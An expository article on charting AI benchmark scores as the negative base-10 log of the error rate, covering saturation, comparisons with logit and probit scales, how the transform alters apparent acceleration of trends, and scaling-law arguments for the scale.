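# Measuring AI capability by the negative log of the benchmark error rate, and the effect on trend estimates near saturation

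## Saturated benchmarks and the negative log transform

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems and track progress over time. They most often report accuracy, the share *a* of items that a system answers correctly. Because accuracy cannot exceed 1, a chart of the best scores over time has to flatten near the top, even if the systems keep improving. One remedy is to chart the logarithm of the share of wrong answers instead.

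Suppose two systems score 98% and 99% on a test of 500 questions. Their points nearly touch on an axis from 0 to 100%, but the first system made ten mistakes and the second made five, so anyone who has to find and fix the mistakes has twice as much work with the first. A one-point gap in the middle of the scale makes a much smaller proportional difference, since scores of 50% and 51% correspond to 250 and 245 mistakes.

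Real leaderboards can look much like this. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists the five best results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, as 99.2, 99.0, 98.3, 98.2 and 98.2%. The highest and lowest of these scores are one percentage point apart, which is the difference between four mistakes and nine.

### Floor, ceiling and saturation

The error rate *e* is one minus the accuracy. In practice, neither spans the full range from 0 to 1. Guessing sets a floor on accuracy. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) points out that a random guesser gets 50% when there are two equally common answers. With four options, it gets 25%. The ceiling, which is the highest score achievable in practice, is often below 100% because some of the answer keys are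 wrong.

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best systems. Akhtar and colleagues also require the best scores to be near the ceiling. They use the term stagnation when the leading systems cluster at lower scores, which better systems may still change.

Saturated benchmarks often stay in use. Ott and colleagues warn that their scores no longer reflect real progress, that differences between systems seldom reach statistical significance, and that more and more of the remaining gain comes from tuning systems to the peculiarities of one test. Any transform that magnifies differences near the top will magnify gains from this tuning along with the rest.

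### The transform

The negative log score *y* is

y = −log10(e) = −log10(1 − a)

The transformed score y is the negative base-10 logarithm of the error rate, which is 1 minus the accuracy. An accuracy of 99% gives an error rate of 0.01, whose logarithm is −2, so y = 2.

One unit of y is a tenfold fall in the error rate. Engineers call this unit a nine because accuracies of 90%, 99% and 99.9% give y values of 1, 2 and 3. Halving the error rate always adds 0.30 to y, whether accuracy rises from 98% to 99% or from 50% to 75%. Perhaps the easiest way to read the score is to raise 10 to the power y, which gives the average number of items per mistake. Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a page of anonymous course notes on safety engineering for AI, uses the same formula for system reliability and tabulates the nines as the mean number of operations between failures. Fractions of a nine need some care, since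 99.5% is 2.3 nines rather than 2.5, which would be 99.68%.

Equal steps in y therefore correspond to equal ratios of error rates. We cannot tell from the formula whether they also correspond to equal amounts of capability, which would make y an interval scale of capability.

The scale starts at 0, because a system that gets everything wrong has an error rate of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Random guessing on a four-option test gives a value of 0.12. The scale has no upper bound, because the error rate can always fall by another factor of ten, and each tenfold fall adds 1 to y. A perfect score has an error rate of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined, but y goes to infinity as the error rate approaches 0.

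Perfect scores, which the transform sends to infinity, are a practical problem as well as a mathematical one. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites perfect scores by GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and 99.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. On the transformed scale, Claude Opus 4.6 is at 2.7 and the other two are at infinity, although only 0.2 percentage points separate them. If each system gets one attempt at each of *n* items, the highest finite value of y is the logarithm of *n*, which corresponds to a single mistake. For 500 items this is also 2.7, so correcting one answer would move a system from 2.7 to infinity.

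### Odds, logit and probit

Statisticians also use other transforms to stretch the scale of a proportion. The odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, *a* / (1 − *a*). The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds and has no upper or lower bound. The probit is the point on a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) below which a share *a* of the distribution lies. The table compares these with the negative log score and has an extra column for the base-10 logarithm of the odds.

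| Accuracy | Error rate | Negative log score y | Odds | Logit | Log odds, base 10 | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| 10% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 | −2.20 | −0.95 | −1.28 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 9 | 2.20 | 0.95 | 1.28 |
| 95% | 5% | 1.30 | 19 | 2.94 | 1.28 | 1.64 |
| 98% | 2% | 1.70 | 49 | 3.89 | 1.69 | 2.05 |
| 99% | 1% | 2.00 | 99 | 4.60 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
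| 99.9% | 0.1% | 3.00 | 999 | 6.91 | 3.00 | 3.09 |

From 90% upwards the columns for y and for the base-10 log odds are nearly the same. The reason is a line of algebra. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so

log10(a / (1 − a)) = log10(a) + y

The base-10 log odds and the negative log score differ only by the logarithm of the accuracy, which is −0.05 at 90%, −0.004 at 99%, and approaches zero as accuracy nears 1. Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, uses this similarity to make log odds easier to read. The base-10 log odds of 0.9999 are about 4, which is roughly the number of nines. The ordinary logit is the base-10 log odds multiplied by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10. This constant factor changes the labels on a chart's axis but not the shape of the plotted data, so the choice between the logit and the negative log score hardly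 matters for systems above 90%.

The choice between y and the log odds (the logit) matters a great deal below 50% accuracy. If the best system on a difficult new benchmark rises from 1% to 10%, it solves ten times as many problems. Its base-10 log odds go up by 1.04, but y goes up by only 0.04. At the low end, y is almost proportional to plain accuracy (about 0.43 times *a*), so early progress looks nearly as flat on y as it does on plain accuracy. Swapping right and wrong answers changes only the sign of the logit, so the logit stretches both ends of the scale equally, while the negative log score stretches only the top. A series that runs from near zero to near 100% will therefore bend differently on the two scales, and any verdict on acceleration, meaning a rise in the slope of a trend over time, will depend on which scale is used.

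The probit grows more slowly than either. Going from 90 to 99% and from 99 to 99.9% each adds one nine, but the first step raises the probit by 1.04 and the second by 0.76. The mathematician John D. Cook gives the exact conversion, n = −log10(Φ(−s)), where n is the number of nines, s the number of standard deviations and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. An approximation is s ≈ 2.37√n − 1.12, so the probit rises roughly with the square root of the number of nines. Cook doubts that the normal distribution describes rare events well, which is a reason to be cautious about using the probit near saturation.

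Finally, odds involve no logarithm. They equal the number of items per mistake, minus one. A rise in accuracy from 87% to 93% increases the odds from 6.7 to 13.3, which some people would describe as a doubling of performance. If the number of nines rose steadily, the odds would grow exponentially.

### Nines of availability and Phred scores

The formula predates its use on AI. Operators of computer services describe availability in nines. A service with three nines may be down for nearly nine hours a year, and one with five nines for about five minutes. Terence Tao proposed the same unit for risk in general in the blog post *Nines of safety* (2021). He warns that the count falls as more people face the risk or as they face it for longer. A danger with a 0.001 probability of occurring on any one day has three nines of safety for a day and only about two for ten days. Similarly, if reliability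 at each step is the same, a benchmark whose items take many steps will tend to show fewer nines than one with short items.

Genetics uses the same formula, multiplied by ten. Sequencing machines read DNA one base at a time, and the program Phred estimates the probability P that each base was read incorrectly. It reports this as a score, Q = −10 log10(P) (Cock, Fields and colleagues, 2010, *The Sanger FASTQ file format for sequences with quality scores*). A negative log score of 3 is therefore the same as a Phred score of 30, and both mean one error in a thousand. Ewing and Green (1998), in *Base-Calling of Automated Sequencer Traces Using Phred. II. Error Probabilities*, showed that the estimated probabilities correspond to actual error rates, and programs that assemble and finish DNA sequences rely on them.

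Geneticists have also faced the choice between log error and logit. In 2004 the company Solexa introduced a score of −10 log10(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that a reading is wrong. This is ten times the base-10 log odds of a correct reading. Solexa wanted to represent poor readings more fully, so its scale ran down to −5 to include a random guess among the four bases, which is wrong three times in four. Phred scores, which use log error, stop at 0. The two scales differ noticeably only for poor readings. Cock and colleagues note that scores of 10 or more, which mean accuracies of about 90% and up, are interchangeable once rounded. Illumina, which bought Solexa in 2006, later switched to Phred scores, but compatibility was at least as much a reason as theory, so the switch doesn't prove that either scale is better.

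An error probability is the natural quantity in both fields because success is normal, the units (minutes of service, bases of DNA) are very numerous and roughly alike, and the harm comes from failures. A laboratory estimates the number of wrong bases in a genome by adding up the error probabilities. Benchmarks fit this description only partly. Their items number in the hundreds or thousands and differ widely in difficulty, and failure is common for most of a benchmark's life. A benchmark's error rate is measured on one set of questions and applies to other questions only to the extent that they resemble that set.

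The documentation of *SolexaQA*, a program that checks the quality of sequencing data, describes log probabilities as unintuitive and cautions that their sums and variances can mislead. The program therefore reports plain probabilities of error. Averages of log probabilities can mislead too. A system with error rates of 10% and 0.1% on two benchmarks of equal size has negative log scores of 1 and 3. Their mean is 2, which corresponds to an error rate of 1%, but the system's actual error rate over the two benchmarks together is about 5%, a negative log score of 1.3. Averaging negative log scores over several benchmarks is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the error rates, so one nearly solved benchmark can raise the average score a lot.

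### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text-based benchmarks for language models, using leaderboard results mostly from 2025 models. They measured saturation with an index built from the five best scores on each benchmark. To calculate it, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, which estimates how much the gap would vary by chance given the number of test items. If this ratio is R, the index is exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the five systems tie, 0.37 when the gap is one standard error, and 0.02 when it is two.

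Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The headline figure of "nearly half" depends on how the index calculates the standard error. It uses the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so that the few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of items don't dominate. The 500 problems of MATH-500 then count as about 22, so the one-point gap at the top is only 0.3 standard errors and the index is 0.92, which is classed as "very high" saturation.

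With all 500 problems counted, the same gap is 1.4 standard errors and the index drops to 0.14, which is "low" on the study's scale. The best and fifth-best systems are indistinguishable under either calculation by the usual 95% criterion, which requires 1.96 standard errors. Across the whole collection, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five classes with all items counted, although the rank correlation was 0.92. Counting all items therefore changes the ranking of benchmarks much less than it changes the number classed as saturated, which would be lower.

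The study found less saturation among benchmarks that experts had written or selected than among others of comparable age, and no difference between public and private test sets. Both findings are tentative, because the groups compared for curation differ markedly in age and only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula for the saturation index includes the number of items.

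Benchmarks were already saturating quickly before large language models. Ott and colleagues collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing and sorted 1,079 series of record scores by the shape of their curves. In 378 of them, scores approached their eventual maximum early and then barely moved.

A logarithm could not relieve all of this crowding. The index of Akhtar and colleagues is high whenever the leading systems' scores are close together, at any level. LiveBench, whose questions are regularly replaced, has an index of 0.99 with its best systems at around 79%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the same index to benchmarks grouped by type of task. The saturated mathematics benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks had stalled well below the maximum. Majumdar's explanation is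 that a writing prompt does not contain enough information to determine the right output, so no system could reach 100%.

On the negative log scale, the one-point spread among the top five on MATH-500 becomes 0.35 nines (2.10 against 1.74), while a 1.1-point spread on LiveBench becomes only about 0.02. Even on MATH-500, the transform only makes the gap easier to see. It stretches the random error along with the scores, so the gap between best and fifth-best remains about 1.4 standard errors.

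### Use of the transform on AI benchmarks

Kim and colleagues provide the clearest application of nines to AI benchmarks. They turned grade-school word problems from the benchmark GSM8K into templates with varying names and numbers, each with roughly 100,000 versions. They had each model answer a problem several times and took the majority answer, sampling most heavily from the versions the model was prone to fail. On one template, with 16 answers per problem, OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b (at low reasoning effort) failed 0.0254% of the time and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.0614% of the time. Both models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 2.4 times as often. Their negative log scores are 3.60 for gpt-oss-20b and 3.21 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

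The same experiments support the doubt about treating benchmark items as interchangeable. On another template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved a single value, the fraction 2/7. The model would have scored considerably more nines on a test that happened to leave out that fraction.

Kim and colleagues report failure rates for a few models at one time and do not track y over the years. No prominent study of AI capability trends uses the negative log score as its headline scale. Most estimate a latent ability, an unobserved number for each system inferred from its results on items or benchmarks of differing difficulty, usually through the logit. Another common measure is the time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Near the top of any single benchmark, the logit-based scales stretch scores almost exactly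 as the negative log score would. However, they treat low scores differently and draw on many benchmarks at once, so harder tests can still distinguish between systems that score near the maximum on an easy one.

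## How the transform changes the shape of a trend

In image recognition, a change of axis reversed one blogger's conclusion about progress. In *Performance Trends in AI* (2017), srconstantin charted the accuracy of programs in ImageNet, an annual competition to label photographs, and concluded that improvement was flattening out. The blogger later accepted the objection that accuracy has to flatten as it nears 100%. On the negative log scale, the same results rose roughly in a straight line from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012. In *More on Progress in Image Recognition* (2017), srconstantin charted six image benchmarks the same way. Performance rose over time on all of them, with one possible exception, and some of the trends looked clearly straight.

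These are judgments by eye, but both charts plot the same competition results, so the change in judgment came entirely from the change of axis. Constructed series can show how this happens, because we know their true shape in advance.

### Slope and curvature

Let a′ be the slope of accuracy over time, in other words the gain per year, and let a″ be the rate at which that slope changes. Differentiating y = −log10(1 − a) gives the slope of the negative log score:

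y′ = a′ / ((1 − a) ln 10)

The slope of y is the slope of accuracy divided by 2.303 times the error rate. A gain of one percentage point a year therefore adds 0.009 a year to y at 50% accuracy, 0.043 at 90% and 0.43 at 99%. Accuracy rises as fast as the error rate falls, so the slope of y is proportional to the share of the remaining errors that disappears each year.

Differentiating again gives the curvature:

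y″ = (a′² + (1 − a) a″) / ((1 − a)² ln 10)

The denominator is always positive, so y accelerates exactly when

a′² + (1 − a) a″ > 0

The first term is never negative. The second is negative when the gains in accuracy are shrinking, but it is multiplied by 1 − a, which is small when accuracy is near 100%. For example, a system at 90% that is gaining 5 points a year still accelerates on y as long as its yearly gain is shrinking by less than 2.5 points a year.

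y accelerates whenever the error rate falls faster than exponentially, even if accuracy gains are getting smaller. An exponential fall removes the same share of the remaining errors every year. y bends upwards if that share grows from year to year and downwards if it shrinks.

If an improving series accelerates in plain accuracy or on the logit scale, it always accelerates on y too, because y rises more and more steeply as either one increases. But a series can accelerate on y without accelerating on either of the other scales. Choosing y over either of them therefore always tilts the result towards acceleration, by an amount that depends on how high the scores are.

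### Three constructed series

The table shows three series, each of which rises at a constant rate on a different scale. In the first, accuracy rises by 10 points a year, from 50% to 90%. In the second, the error rate starts at 50% and halves every year. In the third, the logit rises by 1 a year from −2 to 3, which takes accuracy from 12% to 95%.

| Series | Yearly gains in accuracy (points) | Yearly gains in logit | Yearly gains in y |
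|---|---|---|---|
| Steady accuracy | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0.41, 0.44, 0.54, 0.81 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.18, 0.30 |
| Halving error rate | 25, 12.5, 6.3, 3.1 | 1.10, 0.85, 0.76, 0.73 | 0.301 every year |
| Steady logit | 15.0, 23.1, 23.1, 15.0, 7.2 | 1 every year | 0.08, 0.16, 0.27, 0.35, 0.40 |

If accuracy rises by 10 points a year from 50% to 90%, the yearly gain in y about triples over the four years, because the first 10 points remove a fifth of the errors (from 50% to 40%) and the last 10 remove half (from 20% to 10%). On the logit scale, the yearly gain only doubles. The speed-up factor for this series is therefore 1, 2 or about 3, depending on whether progress is measured in accuracy, logits or y.

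The exact slopes differ even more than the yearly gains, because y′ is inversely proportional to the error rate when accuracy rises steadily. At 90% accuracy the slope of y is five times its value at 50%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the same factor in a common danger threshold that it suggests AI companies adopt. A model crosses the threshold when it makes AI progress at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months. The proposal measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of latent ability, rather than with y. If someone applied the rule to y, with the slope at 50% as the baseline, steady accuracy gains of 10 points a year would trigger it soon after the system passed 90%.

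The natural scale for the series with a halving error rate is y, because it rises by 0.301 every year. The yearly gain in accuracy falls from 25 points to 3, which makes progress look as if it is stalling. The yearly gain in the logit also falls, from 1.10 to 0.73, and approaches 0.69 as accuracy nears 100%.

The transform does not straighten every series. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was the possible exception among srconstantin's six benchmarks. According to the figures in srconstantin's first post, the best programs of 1998 misread 0.7 to 0.8% of the digits. The error rate fell to 0.4% within five years and to 0.21% within about twenty. On the negative log scale, the score rose from about 2.1 to 2.4 in the first five years and to 2.7 over the next fifteen. The yearly gain fell by about two-thirds, so progress slowed on this scale too.

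### The bend around 50% accuracy

The series with a steady logit deserves a closer look, because most published trend studies use logit-based scales. The reciprocal of the error rate equals the odds plus one, and the odds are the exponential of the logit, so

y = log10(1 + exp(logit))

This curve is nearly flat for very negative logits, because the exponential is then tiny and the logarithm of 1 is 0. For large positive logits the 1 is negligible, and y is almost a straight line with a slope of 0.434 per unit of logit. The curve changes from nearly flat to nearly straight and rising around a logit of 0, which is 50% accuracy.

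The slope of y per unit of logit is 0.434 times the accuracy. If the logit rises steadily over time, the slope of y therefore grows in proportion to accuracy, so switching from logit to y makes the trend appear to accelerate. The slope increases ninefold as accuracy rises from 10% to 90%, but by at most 11% after that, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

Analysts often look for acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the breakpoint from the data, divides the later slope by the earlier one, and counts an acceleration if the ratio exceeds a set threshold, such as 2. The paper applies this test to a scale of latent ability derived from many benchmarks through a logistic curve, so progress that is steady in logits forms a straight line on that scale.

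The same kind of fit, applied to the y values of the series whose logit rises steadily, shows a speed-up that is not in the logits. The least-squares lines have slopes of 0.12 and 0.38 a year and meet after 2.4 years, when accuracy is about 60%. The ratio of the slopes is 3.1, well above the threshold of 2. The fit is also close, with no point more than 0.03 from the lines, so an analyst would see no sign of a problem in it.

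The test is already prone to false alarms on the scale Ho and colleagues designed it for. When they ran it on artificial data with no acceleration, it detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. The bend in y would add to these errors, and more data wouldn't help because it would only locate the bend more precisely.

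The logit is not necessarily the true scale either. An analyst who believes that error rates naturally halve at regular intervals could object that the logit creates a false slowdown, as it does for the halving series. It is safest to assume that a break in the trend near 50% accuracy depends on the scale until someone has checked it on both the logit and the negative log of the error rate.

### Averages over several benchmarks

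Trend studies usually combine benchmarks, and the result depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the transform. Suppose a system scores 60% on one benchmark and 99% on another of the same size. The two values of y are 0.40 and 2.00, with a mean of 1.20. If we average the accuracies first, we get 79.5%, which transforms to 0.69.

The order of averaging and transforming can change which system ranks higher. A second system that scores 85% on both benchmarks has a higher mean accuracy than the first (85% against 79.5%) but a lower mean y (0.82 against 1.20).

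The trend changes shape because y gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale. In an average of y, moving from 99% to 99.9% on one benchmark counts as much as moving from 60% to 96% on another, because each cuts the error rate by a factor of ten. If both benchmarks have 1,000 questions, the first improvement adds 9 correct answers and the second adds 360.

Averaging the accuracies first avoids this lopsided weighting but can make steady progress look like it is slowing. Suppose two benchmarks of equal size both start at a 50% error rate, which then halves every year on one and every four years on the other. On each benchmark, y rises in a straight line, and the mean of the two lines rises by 0.19 a year. But the transform of the average accuracy rises by 0.17 in the first year, then by 0.15, 0.12 and 0.11, because the remaining errors come increasingly from the slower benchmark.

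This slowdown can also happen within a single benchmark if it mixes easy and hard questions. Errors on the easy questions disappear first, and the overall error rate then falls only as fast as errors on the hard ones. The trend in y can therefore bend downward even when progress on every kind of question is steady.

### Extrapolation

If the axis determines the shape of a trend, it seems sensible to choose the axis on which past scores look like a straight line and extend that line. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does something like this, using the raw score for a linear trend and its logarithm for an exponential one.

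For any series of rising scores, some increasing transform will make the trend a straight line. Replacing each score with the date on which a system first reached it is one such transform. A straight line on y from a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence that y is the right scale. The evidence would be stronger if y straightened the trends on many benchmarks, so it matters that srconstantin looked at several.

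Short series pose a more practical problem because they look about equally straight on every scale. In the extreme case of two points, a line fits perfectly on any scale. The next table extends two such series, one in which accuracy rose from 20% to 30% in a year and one in which it rose from 70% to 80%. The entries are the number of years from the latest score until the line reaches 90% or 99%.

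| Scale on which the line is straight | From 30%: years to 90% | From 30%: years to 99% | From 80%: years to 90% | From 80%: years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.0 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Logit | 5.6 | 10.1 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Negative log score y | 14.6 | 31.8 | 1.7 | 7.4 |

For the series that has reached 80%, logit and y give similar forecasts, while a straight line on plain accuracy reaches 100% after two years and impossible scores after that. For the series at 30%, the forecast from y differs from the other two. The last year cut the error rate by an eighth, from 80% to 70%, and a straight line on y repeats that proportional cut every year. A straight line on logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.7 each year, which gives much faster progress through the middle of the scale.

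All three lines pass exactly through the same two scores in the lower series, but their forecasts for 90% are almost nine years apart. Extending a line on y from a low starting point is therefore a poor default unless there is reason to expect the error rate to fall exponentially from the start. The arguments for a straight line in log error mostly concern systems that already get most things right.

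The best-fitting curve also varies between real benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compared several curves on the scores of 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. A logistic curve fitted best for both MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It levels off at 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond. For the programming test HumanEval, the best fit was a Gompertz curve, a lopsided S-shape, with a ceiling of 104%.

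No system can score 104%, so the HumanEval figure mainly means that the scores had not yet flattened enough to reveal a ceiling. The other two figures matter more for the negative log score because they imply limits on y. If accuracy levels off at 94%, y cannot exceed 1.22, and at 92% the limit is 1.10. A straight-line trend in y would continue past both limits.

Measures with no upper limit have the same ambiguity. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes estimates of their time horizons, to which analysts usually fit an exponential curve. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the same series. It aimed to locate the point where growth stops speeding up, not to forecast, and it leaves open whether progress will plateau. Both curves can follow the data closely up to that point, but after it the exponential keeps rising ever faster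 while the S-curve levels off.

### Claims that survive a change of scale

An increasing transform never changes which of two scores is higher. Several kinds of claim depend only on such comparisons, so they hold equally for accuracy, logit and y:

- the rank order of systems on one benchmark
- whether a new result is a record
- the date on which a series reaches a given score
- the date on which one system or company overtakes another
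- how many years one company lags behind another in reaching the same score

The rank order survives for a single benchmark but not for an average over several, as the example of the two systems showed.

Claims about the size of a difference may not hold after the transform. Consider two companies whose best systems both have an error rate of 50% today. The leader's error rate halves every year and the follower's every two years. On plain accuracy, the leader is 12.5 points ahead after two years, 9.4 after four and 2.9 after eight, so the follower seems to be catching up. On y, the lead at those times grows from 0.30 to 0.60 to 1.20. The time lag is the same on both axes, since the follower takes eight years to reach the score that the leader reaches in four.

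Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*. They compare developers whose effective training compute grows at different exponential rates. If performance rises with compute and has an upper bound, the performance gap between developers must eventually shrink to zero. The logarithm of one over the error rate has no upper bound, so the gap can persist or grow on that scale. Fogelson et al. also observe that researchers often choose a metric because it ranks models accurately, and typically don't require the distances between scores to be meaningful.

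Estimates of years of progress gained depend just as much on the choice of transform, even though they come in units of time. In the ImageNet competition, the winning programs mislabelled 28.2% of images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet mislabelled only 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that this jump was worth three years of earlier progress on the raw error rate, four on its logarithm and six on its reciprocal.

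From 2010 to 2011 the error rate fell by 2.4 points. AlexNet then reduced it by another 9.4, which is 3.9 years' worth of progress at the old rate, or about three extra years after subtracting the one that had passed. On the log scale the same steps give 5.1 years' worth, or about four extra, and on the reciprocal scale 6.7, or about six extra. AI Impacts considered the logarithm and the reciprocal more plausible than the raw rate, because reducing the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%. There were only two earlier years of data, which was too little to choose between the scales.

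The choice of axis can change an estimate of years gained, but it doesn't affect years of lag. A lag is the time between two dates on which systems reached the same score, and those dates are the same on any axis. To estimate how many years of progress AlexNet was worth, we have to extend the old trend to AlexNet's score, which it had not yet reached, and the result depends on the axis we use.

Speed-up factors also depend on the axis, because they divide the slope in one part of the scale by the slope in another. Ho and colleagues can determine their ability scale only up to a shift and a stretch, but neither changes this ratio, because shifting the scale leaves both slopes unchanged and stretching it multiplies both by the same number. But bending the scale, as the negative log does, changes the ratio. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* similarly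 argues that measurements of AI capability in general can roughly preserve the order of models without determining the rate of progress or whether it is accelerating.

The same problem occurs with school test scores. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (Bond and Lang, 2013) applied order-preserving transforms to American children's reading scores from two large surveys. On the original scales, the gap between Black and white children grew during the early school years. Plausible transforms reversed that growth in one survey and greatly reduced it in the other. Bond and Lang argue that test scores only rank students, so any increasing transform of the scores is potentially as valid as the original scale.

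## Theoretical reasons for using the log of the error rate

We cannot choose a transform from test scores alone, but we might be able to choose one from a theory of how mistakes arise. Two simple theories lead to the log of the error rate. The first is about how language models improve with more training, and the second is about tasks made up of many steps.

### From training loss to the error rate

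A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Part of this loss is irreducible, because nobody could predict text perfectly. The rest, the reducible loss L, falls roughly as a power of C, the amount of computation (or "compute") used in training:

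L = A C^(−α)

Here A and α are positive constants. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this regularity to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly in larger models. If the irreducible loss is negligible, the model gets a token right with a probability of about exp(−L). For an answer of T tokens that must all be right, and whose errors are independent, the accuracy is

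a = exp(−LT)

A smooth fall in the loss can therefore produce a sharp rise in accuracy when answers are long. Fogelson and colleagues extend the argument to the error rate. When LT is small, exp(−LT) is close to 1 − LT, so

e = 1 − exp(−LT) ≈ LT = A T C^(−α)

Taking logarithms gives

y ≈ α log10(C) − log10(A T)

Near the top of a benchmark, the negative log of the error rate rises linearly with the log of compute. At the same compute, answers with ten times as many tokens have ten times the error rate, so longer answers lower the line without changing its slope. If compute grows exponentially, the negative log of the error rate also rises linearly over time.

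Using the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used estimate from 2022, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the compute, which corresponds to a shallow slope (α of about 0.154). Adding a nine, such as moving from 99% to 99.9%, requires 3.32 halvings. With fixed algorithms, that would take 90^3.32, or about 3 million, times as much compute.

In practice, algorithms and hardware improve too. The same paper assumes that each year hardware gives 1.36 times as much computation per dollar, algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient, and leading developers spend 3 times as much. Together, these raise effective compute about elevenfold a year. At that pace the error rate would halve every 22 months, and gaining a nine would take about six years.

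### From step errors to task length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the length of a task. Suppose a task has n steps, each step fails independently with probability e, and a single mistake ruins the whole. The chance of success is then (1 − e)^n. The number of steps at which this chance equals a chosen success rate q is

n = ln(q) / ln(1 − e) ≈ −ln(q) / e

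A model with 90% accuracy on each step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps without error. At 99% accuracy the length rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. Each additional nine in step accuracy therefore multiplies the feasible length by about ten. If a benchmark's items resemble the steps of longer tasks, y, the negative log of the error rate, is approximately the logarithm of the feasible length plus a constant.

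The formula also explains the paper's title. A feasible length of 1 step requires a step accuracy of 50%, and doubling the length to 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps requires 70.7%, 84.1%, 91.7% and 95.8%. The accuracy gain needed for each doubling shrinks from 21 points to 4.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, makes the argument in continuous time by modelling an AI agent as having a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Requiring one more nine of reliability then divides the feasible task length by ten. METR had found that time horizons double about every seven months, so an agent needs about two more years to complete tasks of the same length with one more nine of reliability.

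Ord's argument and the loss argument both support a logarithmic scale, but Ord's two years per nine is hard to reconcile with the loss argument's six. If steps fail independently, a horizon that doubles every seven months means that the error rate per step halves every seven months, about three times as fast as the loss argument predicts. Training with rewards for correct solutions, which the loss argument leaves out, may account for some of the difference.

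### The scale that both arguments support

The approximations in both derivations hide a small but useful point. Without them, −ln(a) equals LT exactly in the token argument, and n equals ln(q) / ln(a) exactly in the step argument, where *a* is the accuracy on one step. The quantity that rises in a straight line is therefore

z = −log10(−ln(a))

The negative log score y approximates z when accuracy is high.

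| Accuracy | z = −log10(−ln a) | Negative log score y | Log odds, base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.36 | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Like the logit, z has no lower bound, but it stretches low scores less. A rise in accuracy from 1% to 10% adds 0.30 to z, 1.04 to the base-10 log odds, and 0.04 to y.

If z rises steadily, y rises 3.7 times as fast at 90% accuracy as at 10%, and 1.4 times as fast as at 50%. So even if the token argument is exactly right, a chart of y will show a false acceleration as benchmark scores rise from low to high. The slope changes by only 5% between 90% and 99% accuracy.

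If compute grows exponentially, accuracy follows a Gompertz curve, which is an asymmetric S-shape. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found that this curve fitted HumanEval best, but that a logistic curve fitted MMLU and GPQA Diamond better. The results on those two benchmarks are evidence against the negative log of the error rate as a universal scale.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, tested them on twelve benchmarks, and found that −ln(a) falls approximately as a power of compute, which is the same as a straight line in z. Curves fitted to the smaller models predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute to within 2 percentage points on average.

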